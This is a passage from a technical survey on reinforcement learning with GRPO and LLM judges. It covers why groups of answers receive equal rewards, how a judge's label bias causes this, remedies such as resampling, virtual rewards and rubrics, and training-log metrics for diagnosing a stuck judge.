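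A direct test would be simple for a token-probability judge. The program would read the log-odds of each answer, add a constant, and only then compute the reward. The constant would stay the same for a whole run and differ between runs, for example −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. It would not change how the judge ranks the answers, so any difference between the policies beyond ordinary variation between runs would come from the label prior. The derivation makes different predictions for each reward when the constant is large and positive:

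| Reward | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | No change | No change |
| Probability | Updates of normal size that mainly discourage the worst answer | Much smaller updates |
| Hard verdict | Almost no updates | Almost no updates |

The log-odds runs would check the experiment, since their results should be the same for every constant apart from random variation. The log p runs would test the explanation of the CommonsenseQA result. If it is right, log p should behave like the probability when the constant is positive and like the log-odds when it is negative. A run with random rewards would provide a floor, as in the experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor.

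A second set of runs could create the preference more naturally by changing the labels of the solved examples in the judge's prompt. The changed examples may also affect how the judge ranks the answers, and comparing these runs with the added-constant runs would separate that effect from the effect of the preference. A further run could subtract the measured prior to test whether calibration restores the lost learning.

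The experiment would need several seeds for each setting. In the runs with log p as the reward, the standard deviation between seeds was up to 4 points. With three seeds per setting, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. Three seeds would be enough to detect a prior that removes most of a 12-point gain, but not one that reduces the gain by two or three points.

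## Training experiments on recovering vanished advantages

Some methods for handling dead groups skip the prompt, some give the answers an advantage from another source, and others change the reward so that ties become rare. Researchers tested most of these methods on mathematics problems, using a program that compares each final answer with a known one. In those tests, unlike with a biased judge, equal rewards meant that the answers were all right or all wrong. None of the tests varied a judge's label prior, so we can only infer from each method's formula how it would behave with a biased judge.

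### Resampling and skipping prompts

The algorithm DAPO replaces dead groups through a step called dynamic sampling. The policy answers each prompt in a batch several times, and the program discards every group whose answers all receive the same reward. It then draws new prompts and repeats the process until the batch is full.

He and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 500 mathematics problems and three seeds. Resampling raised accuracy on MATH from 65.0% with plain GRPO to 68.3%, but the policy had to generate 1.8 times as many answers. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 65.8%. Dropping the dead groups without replacing them gave 67.1% on MATH and 66.2% on GSM8K. Those groups contributed nothing to the gradient, and the runs had no KL penalty, so dropping them could change only the scale of each update. Some of the gain from resampling may also come from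 this change in scale, or from variation between runs.

To avoid generating useless answers, GRESO predicts from a prompt's training history whether the rewards will all be equal, and skips likely cases with some probability. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, compared GRESO with DAPO's resampling on two Qwen3 base models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

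| Method | Answers generated | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | Baseline | 31.1 | 49.9 |
| Resampling | Same number | 30.6 | 35.1 |
| Resampling | 3–5 times as many | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| GRESO | Same number | 29.6 | 35.9 |
| GRESO | 3–5 times as many | 32.4 | 49.0 |

Both methods did much worse than plain GRPO on the larger model when given the same number of answers. That model at first solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, so filtering probably left it with very few updates. Neither method improved the model's average, even with several times as many answers.

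If the judge causes the ties, resampling requires many more answers and hides the problem. Suppose the judge accepts 98% of answers on every prompt, so that 85% of groups of eight are tied. Filling a batch then takes about 6.7 times as many answers, all of which the judge must score. The finished batch contains no tied groups, so a log that covers only this batch doesn't show how many were discarded. About 93% of the surviving groups have exactly one rejected answer, which gets an advantage of −2.65. The policy learns something useful if the judge rejected that answer for a real flaw. But if the rejection was an accident of wording, resampling selects such accidents from thousands of answers and fills the batch with them.

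Resampling can also change what the policy trains on. If the judge favours "Yes" more strongly on medical questions, resampling will replace more of the medical prompts with others. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, observed a similar shift with a different cause. They took the reward for 70% of their prompts from a judge that always ranked one answer above another, and for the other 30% from programs that checked mathematics and multiple-choice answers. Dynamic sampling discarded 35–49% of the program-checked groups and none of the judged ones, which raised the judged share to roughly 80%. Each step took 2.27 times as long as with the judge alone. They missed the shift at first because they monitored only the judged prompts. A saturated judge would instead shift the mix towards program-checked prompts.

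GRESO would use less compute with a saturated judge, but it would also collect less evidence of the fault, because it would skip many of the prompts on which the judge accepts everything. If a developer corrected the label prior halfway through training, GRESO's stored history would still come from the old judge, so it could keep skipping prompts that had become useful.

### Advantages for groups with equal rewards

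Le and colleagues argue that a dead group still contains information, since the policy can learn from eight correct answers even without a wrong one for contrast. Their method, RL-ZVP, gives each token an advantage based on its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was at that point. Let H be the token's entropy, H_max the highest entropy in the same answer, and α a small constant:

All answers correct: A = α·H

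All answers wrong: A = −α·(H_max − H)

With α = 0.1, tokens with entropies of 0.1, 1 and 3 get advantages of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.30 in a correct answer. In a wrong answer, the same tokens get −0.29, −0.20 and 0. The aim is to reinforce the uncertain choices that led to a correct answer, while leaving the policy free to revisit such choices after a wrong one. Groups with unequal rewards keep their ordinary GRPO advantages.

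RL-ZVP raised average accuracy to 33.9% for the 1.7B model and 55.1% for the 8B model, about 3 and 5 points above plain GRPO with the same number of answers. The gain depended on the size of the advantages. On three benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with RL-ZVP and 46.8% with GRPO. Replacing the entropy formula with a plain +1 or −1 gave 46.9%, so the sign alone added almost nothing. Tripling α to 0.3 lowered the average to 45.8%.

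RL-ZVP takes the sign of the advantage from the judge's verdict, so a wrong verdict can give the advantage the wrong sign. In the medical example, RL-ZVP would reinforce the three answers without a pregnancy warning along with the five that have one. If the judge rejected every answer, no token would get a positive advantage, even in a good answer. Rubric scores would cause another problem, because the formula counts any tie above zero as correct. If eight poor answers all scored 0.1 out of 1, RL-ZVP would reinforce all of them. Le and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards and describe graded or ambiguous feedback as an open challenge.

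AVSPO, from He and colleagues, adds invented rewards to a dead group. They call these virtual rewards because no answers belong to them. The program acts when the share of dead groups in the batch exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts during training:

1. It multiplies the group size G by the square root of the share of dead groups and rounds up. This gives K, the number of virtual rewards.
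2. If the answers share a positive reward r, it spreads the virtual rewards evenly between 0 and r. If they share a reward of 0, it spreads them evenly up to 0.1.
3. It computes the mean and standard deviation over the real and virtual rewards together, and uses them for the advantages of the real answers.

Suppose 55% of groups are dead and each group has eight answers, so K is 6. If every real reward is 1, the virtual rewards lower the mean to 0.79, and all eight answers get an advantage of 0.73. If every real reward is 0, the virtual rewards raise the mean to 0.025, and all eight get −0.73.

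He et al. trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 problems each. AVSPO's average over seven benchmarks was 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO's, and the share of dead groups fell from 28–45% to 11–18%. But training damaged some abilities under both methods. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on GSM8K before training, 71.8% after GRPO and 77.4% after AVSPO. Even with AVSPO, five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K than before training, so on this benchmark the method mostly limited the harm from training.

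In a separate test on a 1.5B model, accuracy on MATH was 58.6% with GRPO. Adding virtual rewards only to groups with all wrong answers raised it to 63.2%, and adding them only to groups with all correct answers raised it to 60.8%. A judge that favours "Yes" would mostly produce groups marked all correct, where virtual rewards helped less even when the verdicts were accurate.

He and colleagues also prove what the shared advantage does on average. In a group where every answer was correct, the expected update is

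A · ∇ log p

where p is the probability that the policy writes a correct answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. (The proof leaves out GRPO's cap on changes and its division by answer length.) The update therefore tends to raise p.

With a judge, p becomes the probability that the policy writes an answer the judge accepts. If the judge accepts everything, p is 1 whatever the policy does, so log p stays at zero and the expected update vanishes. But each individual update still reinforces the eight answers the policy happened to sample, so the policy drifts at random and may narrow its range of answers.

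AVSPO's full objective also divides each answer's contribution by its length, which makes the drift affect answer length. When every answer has the same advantage A, the expected update is A times the gradient of the average of 1/length. A judge that always outputs "Yes" would therefore push the policy towards shorter answers, and one that always outputs "No" would push it towards longer ones. The effect would grow as more groups saturated, because K would also grow. If every group were saturated, the shared advantage would be 0.81 instead of 0.73.

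*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58.77% of the steps in an ordinary GRPO run had equal rewards, with the share rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Its method gives each token a signal based on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the answer's advantage normally determines the signal's direction. When the advantage is zero, the method uses the sign of the raw reward instead. This is a similar weakness, because a saturated judge would again determine the direction.

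### Baselines across the batch

A simpler way to keep dead groups in training is to compare each reward with the mean of the whole batch:

A = (r − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

Suppose a batch contains one medical and one legal prompt, with eight answers each. The judge accepts all the medical answers and half of the legal ones. The batch mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and every rejected one gets −1.73. All eight medical answers now affect the policy. This helps if they are correct, but does harm if the judge merely favours "Yes" on medical questions.

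This method and AVSPO would respond differently to a uniformly saturated judge. With this method, if the judge accepted every answer to every prompt, the batch mean would be 1 and every advantage would be zero, so training would stop and the fault would be easy to see. A label prior that varies between subjects is more dangerous because the batch would still have a normal spread of rewards.

There is little evidence on whether batch baselines recover the lost signal. In the runs by Su and colleagues, REINFORCE++ compared rewards across the batch, while RLOO compared answers to the same prompt. With hard verdicts, REINFORCE++ scored 1.0 to 1.9 points higher than RLOO on the exam questions and 0 to 1.0 points lower on mathematics. The algorithms differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain these small gaps.

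### Rubrics with more criteria

The methods so far accept the rewards as given. Another approach is to ask the judge more questions, so that different responses to the same prompt are less likely to get the same total. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each role writes three to seven criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. The program removes exact duplicates, asks the judge a yes/no question for each remaining criterion, and uses the weighted share of Yes verdicts as the reward in GRPO.

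A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward scored 1.7 points higher on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, than one trained with the best rubric written from a single viewpoint. The gain was 3.4 points on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider coverage of what makes an answer good. Fewer ties may also have contributed, but the comparison does not separate the two effects.

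Adding criteria would make ties much rarer, even with a biased judge. In the earlier rubric example with a Yes-rate of 98%, the share of dead groups would fall from 27% with eight criteria to 9% with 15 and 2% with 25. Each criterion would still be as saturated as before, however. If seven answers pass every criterion and the eighth fails one, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, whether the failed criterion has a weight of 3 or 1. A random rejection on a minor point can therefore have as much influence as a dangerous omission.

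Extra criteria help when they describe faults that the judge can recognise. Replacing "gives good medical advice" with separate questions about dose, interactions and pregnancy might help. Adding several more vague questions would mostly reduce the number of dead groups and do little to help the judge identify faults.

### Comparisons within the group

A judge can also compare answers to the same prompt with one another. *Pref-GRPO*, a method for training image generators, compares the images in a group pair by pair and rewards each one with its share of wins. This is meant to avoid rewards based on tiny score differences, which GRPO enlarges when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

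Pairwise comparison does not fully solve that problem. If the judge ranks eight answers consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, however close the answers are in quality. GRPO then gives the best answer an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53. The differences would be large even without dividing by the standard deviation, because the comparisons turn small gaps in quality into wins and losses. The method therefore helps only if the judge compares answers more reliably than it scores them separately.

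Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute, since a group of 16 answers has 120 pairs. Raj and colleagues arranged the 16 answers in a ring and compared each one with its two neighbours, which took 16 comparisons. Each answer appeared first in one comparison and second in the other, to cancel any position bias in the judge.

Raj and colleagues state that forcing the judge to pick a winner prevents dead groups. This would have an exception if the reward counted only wins. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every answer one win and one loss, so the rewards would all be equal. That would be a better outcome than turning the position bias into advantages. (Their judge also gave each answer a helpfulness score, which could break such ties.)

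The policy trained with these comparisons gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It lost 24 to 38 points of F1 on tasks that required it to copy a short answer from a text. Its answers usually still contained the correct words, but it had started to put them in full sentences. Every group had reward differences, but training on some of those differences led the policy to write in a way that made it worse at other tasks.

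### When verification is inconclusive

Some checkers cannot always determine whether an answer is correct. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on mathematics without an answer key. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer goes to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If Lean verifies the answer, the solutions that reached it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If it doesn't, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to translate the problem or find a proof.

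A fallback reward called ResZero handles inconclusive cases. It gives the most common answer a small penalty and rewards each remaining solution according to how many of the other remaining solutions share its answer. The rewards always sum to zero.

Suppose five solutions give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, and Lean can't verify 12. The majority share is 5/8. Among the three remaining solutions, each 15 agrees with one of the other two, a support of 0.5, while the 9 has a support of 0. The average support is 0.33. ResZero subtracts this average, multiplies by the majority share and adds the small penalty and a correction that keeps the sum at zero:

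| Answer | Solutions | ResZero reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | −0.002 | −0.03 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.108 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.204 | −2.26 |

The policy hardly moves away from 12 in this case. It mainly shifts from 9 to 15, which is a mistake if 9 is correct. ResZero therefore assumes that agreement within the minority is useful evidence.

Chen and colleagues compared several fallbacks. The table gives average scores in percent over nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability.

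| Reward when Lean cannot verify | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every solution | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| 1 for a randomly chosen answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| 1 for the most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key used throughout | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Giving every solution zero creates a dead group, but it lowered scores by only 0.7 to 1.9 points compared with ResZero. Compared with zero rewards, random rewards lowered scores by 2.8 to 6.2 points. Rewarding the most common answer lowered them by 5.2 and 9.1 points on the Qwen models and made almost no difference on Llama. These results are the best evidence here that a dead group can be better than an invented reward, and a reason to be cautious about using AVSPO or RL-ZVP with an unreliable judge.

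JURY-RL also leaves some groups with zero advantage. If all eight solutions give the same answer, they all get a reward of 1 when Lean verifies it, and ResZero gives them all 0 when it doesn't. The method also depends on the checker. If a judge that always approves replaced Lean, JURY-RL would become majority voting, which scored 0.9 to 2.8 points lower on average in the same experiments. On the training problems, 75.9% of the answers accepted by an LLM judge were correct, compared with 84.5% for the Lean system.

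### Training the judge itself

Developers also use GRPO to train judges. The judge is then the policy, and a group consists of several verdicts on the same case. If the verdicts are all the same, they all receive the same reward for correctness.

Raj and colleagues describe such a case. Their judge read two responses, gave each a helpfulness score and had to say which was better. In 78% of groups, it chose the same response in every sample. The verdicts in such a group could be all correct or all wrong, but either way a reward based only on the choice would have given them all zero advantage.

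They kept a training signal by also rewarding calibration, here meaning scores close to those in the labelled data. A correct choice earned 4 points, and errors in the ranking score and the two helpfulness scores reduced the reward:

−1.2·h(ranking error) − 0.6·[h(first score error) + h(second score error)]

The function h is the Huber loss, which is half the square of a small error and grows linearly for larger ones. Suppose two verdicts choose the correct side and have accurate helpfulness scores, but their ranking errors are 0.5 and 1. They earn rewards of 3.85 and 3.40, so the judge can still learn to prefer the first.

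Raj and colleagues subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. If half the verdicts in a group earned 3.85 and half earned 3.40, the advantages would be 0.225 and −0.225. Dividing would raise them to 1 and −1, the same size as in a group where half the verdicts chose the wrong side. Without the division, choosing correctly still matters much more than improving the scores. Calibration kept improving during training while accuracy did not, which is consistent with the extra term supplying most of the later signal.

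This remedy requires a target score for every case, which Raj and colleagues obtained from another language model. A rubric judge grading a policy's new answers has no such targets. In a separate run training a policy on checkable tasks, Raj and colleagues kept the division but never let the divisor fall below 0.05. In the earlier example of a strong Yes prior, where the spread was 0.0022, this floor would shrink the advantages to about 4% of their usual size. It would prevent noise from producing full-sized updates, but it would also suppress real differences between soft scores near 1.

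Resampling can strengthen a label preference in a judge being trained. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier with rewards from true labels. On a set of peer reviews, only 21.9% of groups contained both right and wrong verdicts, so the team resampled as DAPO does, but filled a separate quota for each true label.

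On hospital records, where 22% of patients were readmitted, the quotas raised macro-F1 from 0.586 to 0.652. Without them, the classifier predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. On legal contracts, leaving out the quotas made little difference (0.857 against 0.851). Developers can balance by label only if they know the correct labels, which they usually do when training a judge but not when using one as the reward.

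### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the rewards are equal. For causes that involve a faulty judge, the remedies given below are inferred from the formulas.

| Cause of the equal rewards | Suitable remedy | Remedies that may hide or worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| All answers meet the standard | Skip the prompt or use harder ones | Forced rankings |
| All answers fail, and the checker is accurate | RL-ZVP, AVSPO, partial credit or easier prompts | Random rewards |
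| A label prior puts every answer on the same side of the threshold | Use log-odds as the reward, or subtract a prior estimated from other prompts | Resampling, GRESO, RL-ZVP, AVSPO |
| Soft scores round to the same value | Store log-odds, or 1 − p when p is near 1 | Resampling, RL-ZVP, AVSPO |
| The judge cannot tell the answers apart | Clearer criteria, a better judge or pairwise comparisons that agree with trusted labels | More vague criteria, RL-ZVP, AVSPO |
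| The checker reaches no conclusion | Zero reward or ResZero | Rewarding the most common answer |
| A judge in training gives the same verdict every time | A calibration reward without division, or resampling balanced by true label | Resampling without balancing |

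## Measurements that reveal a stuck judge during training

A diagnosis can start with the number of groups in which all rewards are equal, which training logs usually record. The right remedy depends on why the rewards are equal, and the logs rarely include the reason.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He and colleagues define the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) as the share of groups in a batch whose within-group spread s is below a small threshold τ:

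ACR = (groups with s < τ) / (all groups)

With τ = 0.000001, this rate is the share of dead groups, which was 28–45% in their ordinary GRPO runs. GRPO already computes s for every group, so the metric needs almost no extra computation.

They also tested whether a high ACR early in training predicts a poor result. They trained 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. For each, they averaged the ACR over the first 100 steps and compared it with the final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The correlation was −0.785, so a straight line accounts for about 62% of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.617):

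final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × early ACR

This line predicts an accuracy of 45.5% for an early ACR of 0.2 and 33.6% for an early ACR of 0.6. A developer comparing many configurations could use it to stop the least promising ones early.

The correlation does not show how much a particular run would gain from a lower ACR, because the factors that varied can affect both the ACR and the MATH-500 score. A larger model solves more of the hard problems at the start, so fewer of its groups are all wrong, but it would probably score higher on MATH-500 anyway. Increasing the group size lowers the ACR even if nothing else changes, because larger groups are less often unanimous.

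Tests of AVSPO, which adds invented rewards to dead groups, provide better causal evidence. He et al. compared four ways of choosing those rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All four lowered the ACR, from 0.40 to between 0.15 and 0.22, and accuracy rose most with the method that lowered it most. But the invented rewards also change the size of the updates, so the lower ACR may not explain the whole gain in accuracy.

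A program checked the answers in all these runs, so a high ACR meant that the problems were too easy or too hard. With an LLM judge, it can also mean that the judge is stuck. Splitting the dead groups by their shared reward helps a little in distinguishing these causes. In the plain GRPO runs of the 1.5B model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. A growing preference for "Yes" would raise only the all-correct share, but so would an improving policy. Developers should also compute the ACR before any resampling or invented rewards, which lower it without changing the judge.

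### Groups just above the threshold

The threshold of 0.000001 works for hard verdicts but misses groups whose soft scores are nearly equal. The saturated 8B probe gave its groups an average spread of 0.0005, which is 500 times the threshold, so the ACR could have been zero while every reward was close to 1.

Logging the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of s shows this kind of saturation. Comparing them with ε, the constant in GRPO's denominator, shows whether the updates have shrunk as well.

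### What training libraries log

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, logs two relevant metrics. One of them, `reward_std`, is easy to misread because its definition varies between versions. The current development documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, defines it as the standard deviation of the rewards over the full batch. An earlier version, *TRL documentation*, defined it as the average standard deviation within groups. The training library swift also computes `reward_std` within each group and then averages.

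Rewards can vary widely across a batch even when they are identical within every group and group-relative training therefore has no signal. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to every answer for half of the prompts and 0 to every answer for the other half. The standard deviation over the batch is 0.5, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1, but the standard deviation within each group is zero. The variance over the batch is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means, and group-relative training learns only from the variance within groups.

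*The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends the within-group standard deviation as the most important metric for GRPO, with a warning when it falls below 0.05. The recommendation is sound, but the instruction to read the value from TRL's `reward_std` is out of date, because `reward_std` as currently defined no longer measures the within-group standard deviation.

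TRL's second metric, `frac_reward_zero_std`, is the share of samples in groups whose rewards have zero spread. It matches the ACR for hard verdicts. Hugging Face interprets zero spread to mean that the answers are all correct or all incorrect, which is true only if the grader is accurate.

Other libraries and papers use different names. For training image generators, verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026) lists `zero_std_ratio`, the share of dead groups, and `std_mean`, the average within-group spread. It describes a falling `std_mean` as the earlier warning of saturation. This makes sense for soft scores, whose spread can shrink a long way before it reaches zero. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary, which is one minus the dead share.

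RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists the largest, mean and smallest advantage in the batch. If the largest and smallest are both zero, no group is providing a reward signal. But a single group with differing rewards makes both values nonzero, even if every other group has no signal. The mean is of little use here because advantages within a group always average zero.

These totals don't show which rubric criteria are stuck. TRL logs a separate mean and standard deviation for each reward function, so a developer can track a recurring criterion by giving it its own function. For criteria written for a single prompt, the program has to save the judge's individual verdicts.

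### Why a loss of zero is not a symptom

A healthy GRPO run can have a loss of zero, although developers who see one often suspect that training has stopped. GRPO multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the probability of the answer's tokens under the current policy divided by their probability under the policy that generated them. If the policy is updated only once per batch, the two policies are identical when the program computes the loss, so every ratio is 1. The reward part of the loss is then the negative of the average advantage, which is zero.

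The gradient need not be zero. For two answers with advantages of 1 and −1, the loss is −(1 − 1)/2 = 0, but its gradient is

−½ (∇ log P(first answer) − ∇ log P(second answer))

A step against this gradient makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable. In a dead group, both advantages are zero, so the gradient is zero.

In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user posted a log in which all 48 entries show a loss of 0.0. But the gradient norm, which measures the gradient's overall size, stays between 0.066 and 0.125, and the reported reward standard deviation is between 0.52 and 0.79. A reply explains that only the KL penalty contributes to the loss. The logged values are consistent with this, since the average KL divergence of about 0.00054 multiplied by the penalty's weight of 0.04 gives 0.000022, the final training loss. A log rounded to four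 decimals would show that as zero.

The log also contains a nearly constant reward that the loss could not have revealed. One of the two parts of the user's total reward was for correct formatting. It averaged exactly 1.0 in 40 of the 48 entries, so in those steps it did not affect the comparison between answers.

The loss isn't always zero in a healthy run. TRL's current formula divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives longer answers more weight. If the answer with an advantage of 1 has 100 tokens and the one with −1 has 300, the loss is −(100 − 300)/400 = 0.5. Making several updates per batch can also make the loss nonzero, because it moves the ratios away from 1.

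The gradient norm is a better indicator, as long as no KL penalty contributes to it. TRL now sets the penalty's weight to zero by default, so the gradient is exactly zero for a batch in which every group's rewards are all equal.

The average reward also doesn't show whether the policy has learned the task or the judge has started accepting everything. In von Csefalvay's example, a group's rewards go from 0, 0, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 1, so the average rises from 0.25 to 1 as the training signal disappears.

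### Tests of the judge

**Label counts and decision entropy.** The cheapest test is to count the judge's labels. Decision entropy summarises the counts in one number:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of decisions with label k. Entropy is 1 bit for an even split between Yes and No, 0.14 bits for 98% Yes, and 0 for a judge that always outputs the same label. It is the same for 98% Yes and 98% No, so the log should also include the count of each label.

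*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures whether a judge returns the same verdict when its instructions are reworded. A judge that always outputs "YES" would get a perfect score, so the paper also measures decision entropy, which would be zero for such a judge. None of the 25 judges came close to this, as the lowest entropy on any task was 0.88 bits. However, on the tasks with two labels, each label was correct half the time, so a fair judge's entropy should have been near 1 bit.

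A policy's answers aren't evenly split between good and bad. If 98% of them meet the criterion, an accurate judge's verdicts have an entropy of 0.14 bits, so the test is more informative on a fixed set with equal numbers of good and bad answers. During training, the program should compute entropy within each group and then average across groups. A judge that accepts every answer on half of the prompts and rejects every answer on the rest has one bit of entropy overall, but zero within each group.

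**Spread of the log-odds.** Logging the within-group spread of the raw log-odds alongside that of the rewards shows where the differences between answers disappear. In the earlier example with a strong Yes prior, the two spreads were 0.74 and 0.0022, so the conversion to a reward removed most of the difference. If both spreads are tiny, the answers may be alike, or the judge may not respond to their differences. A large spread in log-odds doesn't prove that the judge is stuck, since harmless variations in wording can also cause it.

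One test is to give the judge a blank answer. The correct verdict is usually No, so a confident Yes is clear evidence of a fault. A No is much weaker evidence that the judge is sound, because a judge may reject blank text and still accept every fluent answer.

**Swapped labels.** Huang's reversed question can also reveal a stuck judge during training. The program asks whether each answer *fails* the criterion, converts the reply back, and compares it with the original verdict. Omitting the conversion produces false alarms. The first version of *JudgeSense* omitted it for one instruction, so judges that answered correctly both times counted as inconsistent. The researchers recognised that the fault was in the benchmark because all the judges appeared to change their verdicts at nearly the same rate.

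A developer can test the judge on **planted pairs**, each made of an answer that meets the criterion and a copy edited to fail it, for example by replacing a required pregnancy warning with a neutral sentence of the same length. The developer then knows which answer should score higher without needing a human label. If the original has higher log-odds of Yes but both get a Yes, the judge can detect the fault and the threshold is wrong. If the copy scores as high as the original over many pairs, changing the threshold cannot help. Planted faults may be easier to detect than the policy's own mistakes, so a judge that passes this test may still fail in training.

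The most direct test is to regrade every answer in a random sample of dead groups with a stronger judge. If it finds both good and bad answers in many groups, the training judge is missing real differences. If it finds no such mix in any of 50 groups, the true share of dead groups with a mix is probably below 6%, assuming the stronger judge is accurate.

The stronger judge may share the weaker one's errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes. Choosing a judge from another family helps, and humans should check some of its verdicts.

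### Agreement across prompts and within them

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels over a large set of answers. A judge can do well on this test and still be useless for group-relative training. For example, two answers to an easy prompt might have trusted labels of 0.8 and 1.0, and two answers to a hard prompt might have labels of 0.2 and 0.4. If the judge gives 0.9 to both answers in the first pair and 0.3 to both in the second, the correlation over all four answers is 0.95, but neither group provides any reward signal because the scores within it are identical.

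*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores. For the within-prompt correlation, Landesberg first subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, much as GRPO subtracts the group mean.

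| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of responses with equal judge scores | 66.5% |
| Untied pairs in the right order | 67.6% |
| All pairs in the right order, counting ties as half | 55.2% |

About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts. The scores partly reflected which prompts tended to get good responses, which raised the overall correlation but didn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg used the scores to pick the best of four responses, the improvement over random choice was only 21% of what perfect selection would have achieved.

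Ties were common because the judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. If the tie rate of 66.5% covers all six pairs for each prompt, at least a third of the prompts must have had four equal scores, because if any score differs, at most three of the six pairs can tie. Those prompts would be dead groups in GRPO. Answers from a single policy may tie even more often, since most of these responses came from different models or system prompts.

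The judge could tell many of the tied responses apart when it compared them directly. Landesberg gave the same judge 3,662 pairs of responses that it had scored equally but that had different reference scores. It picked a winner 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of those cases. Accuracy was 66.3% where the reference scores were close and 94.1% where they were far apart. Direct comparison is therefore another useful test for dead groups, and it doesn't need a second model. The program should run each comparison in both orders to detect position bias.

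### From a training log to a decision

The values in this example are invented. A policy is learning to write medical answers. A token-probability judge gives each answer a Yes or No on one criterion, and the reward is 1 or 0. Each group has eight answers, and the run has no KL penalty.

| Logged value | Step 50 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Average reward | 0.71 | 0.97 |
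| Standard deviation over the batch | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Dead groups | 22% | 81% |
| Dead groups in which every verdict is Yes | 20% | 81% |
| Average log-odds | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Average within-group spread of log-odds | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The loss does not help diagnose the problem. The other values show that most groups have stopped contributing and that every verdict in those groups is Yes. The spread of the log-odds has hardly changed, so different answers still affect the judge differently. But the policy may have learned the criterion, in which case those differences reflect only wording.

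The developer first submits a blank answer. The judge correctly rejects it, but this doesn't rule out a bias toward "Yes". The developer then takes 40 answers that meet the criterion and makes a copy of each with the required information replaced by neutral text. The judge gives the copy lower log-odds than the original in 37 of the 40 pairs, but still accepts 31 of the copies. When the developer asks whether those 31 copies fail the criterion, the judge answers "Yes" for 24 of them. It has therefore said that the same 24 copies both meet and fail the criterion, so it favours either the word "Yes" or the affirmative answer.

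These tests show a fault, but not how often it affects training. To find out, the developer draws 50 dead groups at random and grades their 400 answers with a stronger judge from another model family. The stronger judge finds both good and bad answers in 33 groups and only good answers in the other 17. Two people check 40 of its verdicts and agree with 37. Most of the dead groups therefore contain differences in quality that the reward misses.

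Before changing the reward, the developer checks whether the log-odds rank good answers above bad ones. In the 33 mixed groups, a good answer has higher log-odds than a bad one in 79% of pairs. If the figure had been near 50%, a reward based on the log-odds would have trained the model mostly on noise, and the developer would have needed a clearer criterion or a better judge.

In the 17 groups with only good answers, the log-odds have an average spread of 0.35, compared with 0.91 in the mixed groups. Standard GRPO would divide by each group's spread, which would make updates from both kinds of group the same size. The developer uses the log-odds as the reward without that division, so updates from the groups with only good answers are only about 40% as large as those from the mixed groups. Training restarts from a checkpoint saved before most groups stopped providing a reward signal, and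 the developer repeats the test with the stronger judge every 100 steps.

If the stronger judge had found mixed answers in only one or two of the 50 groups, the equal rewards would have been correct. The developer could have kept the judge and switched to harder prompts.

### Spread without validity

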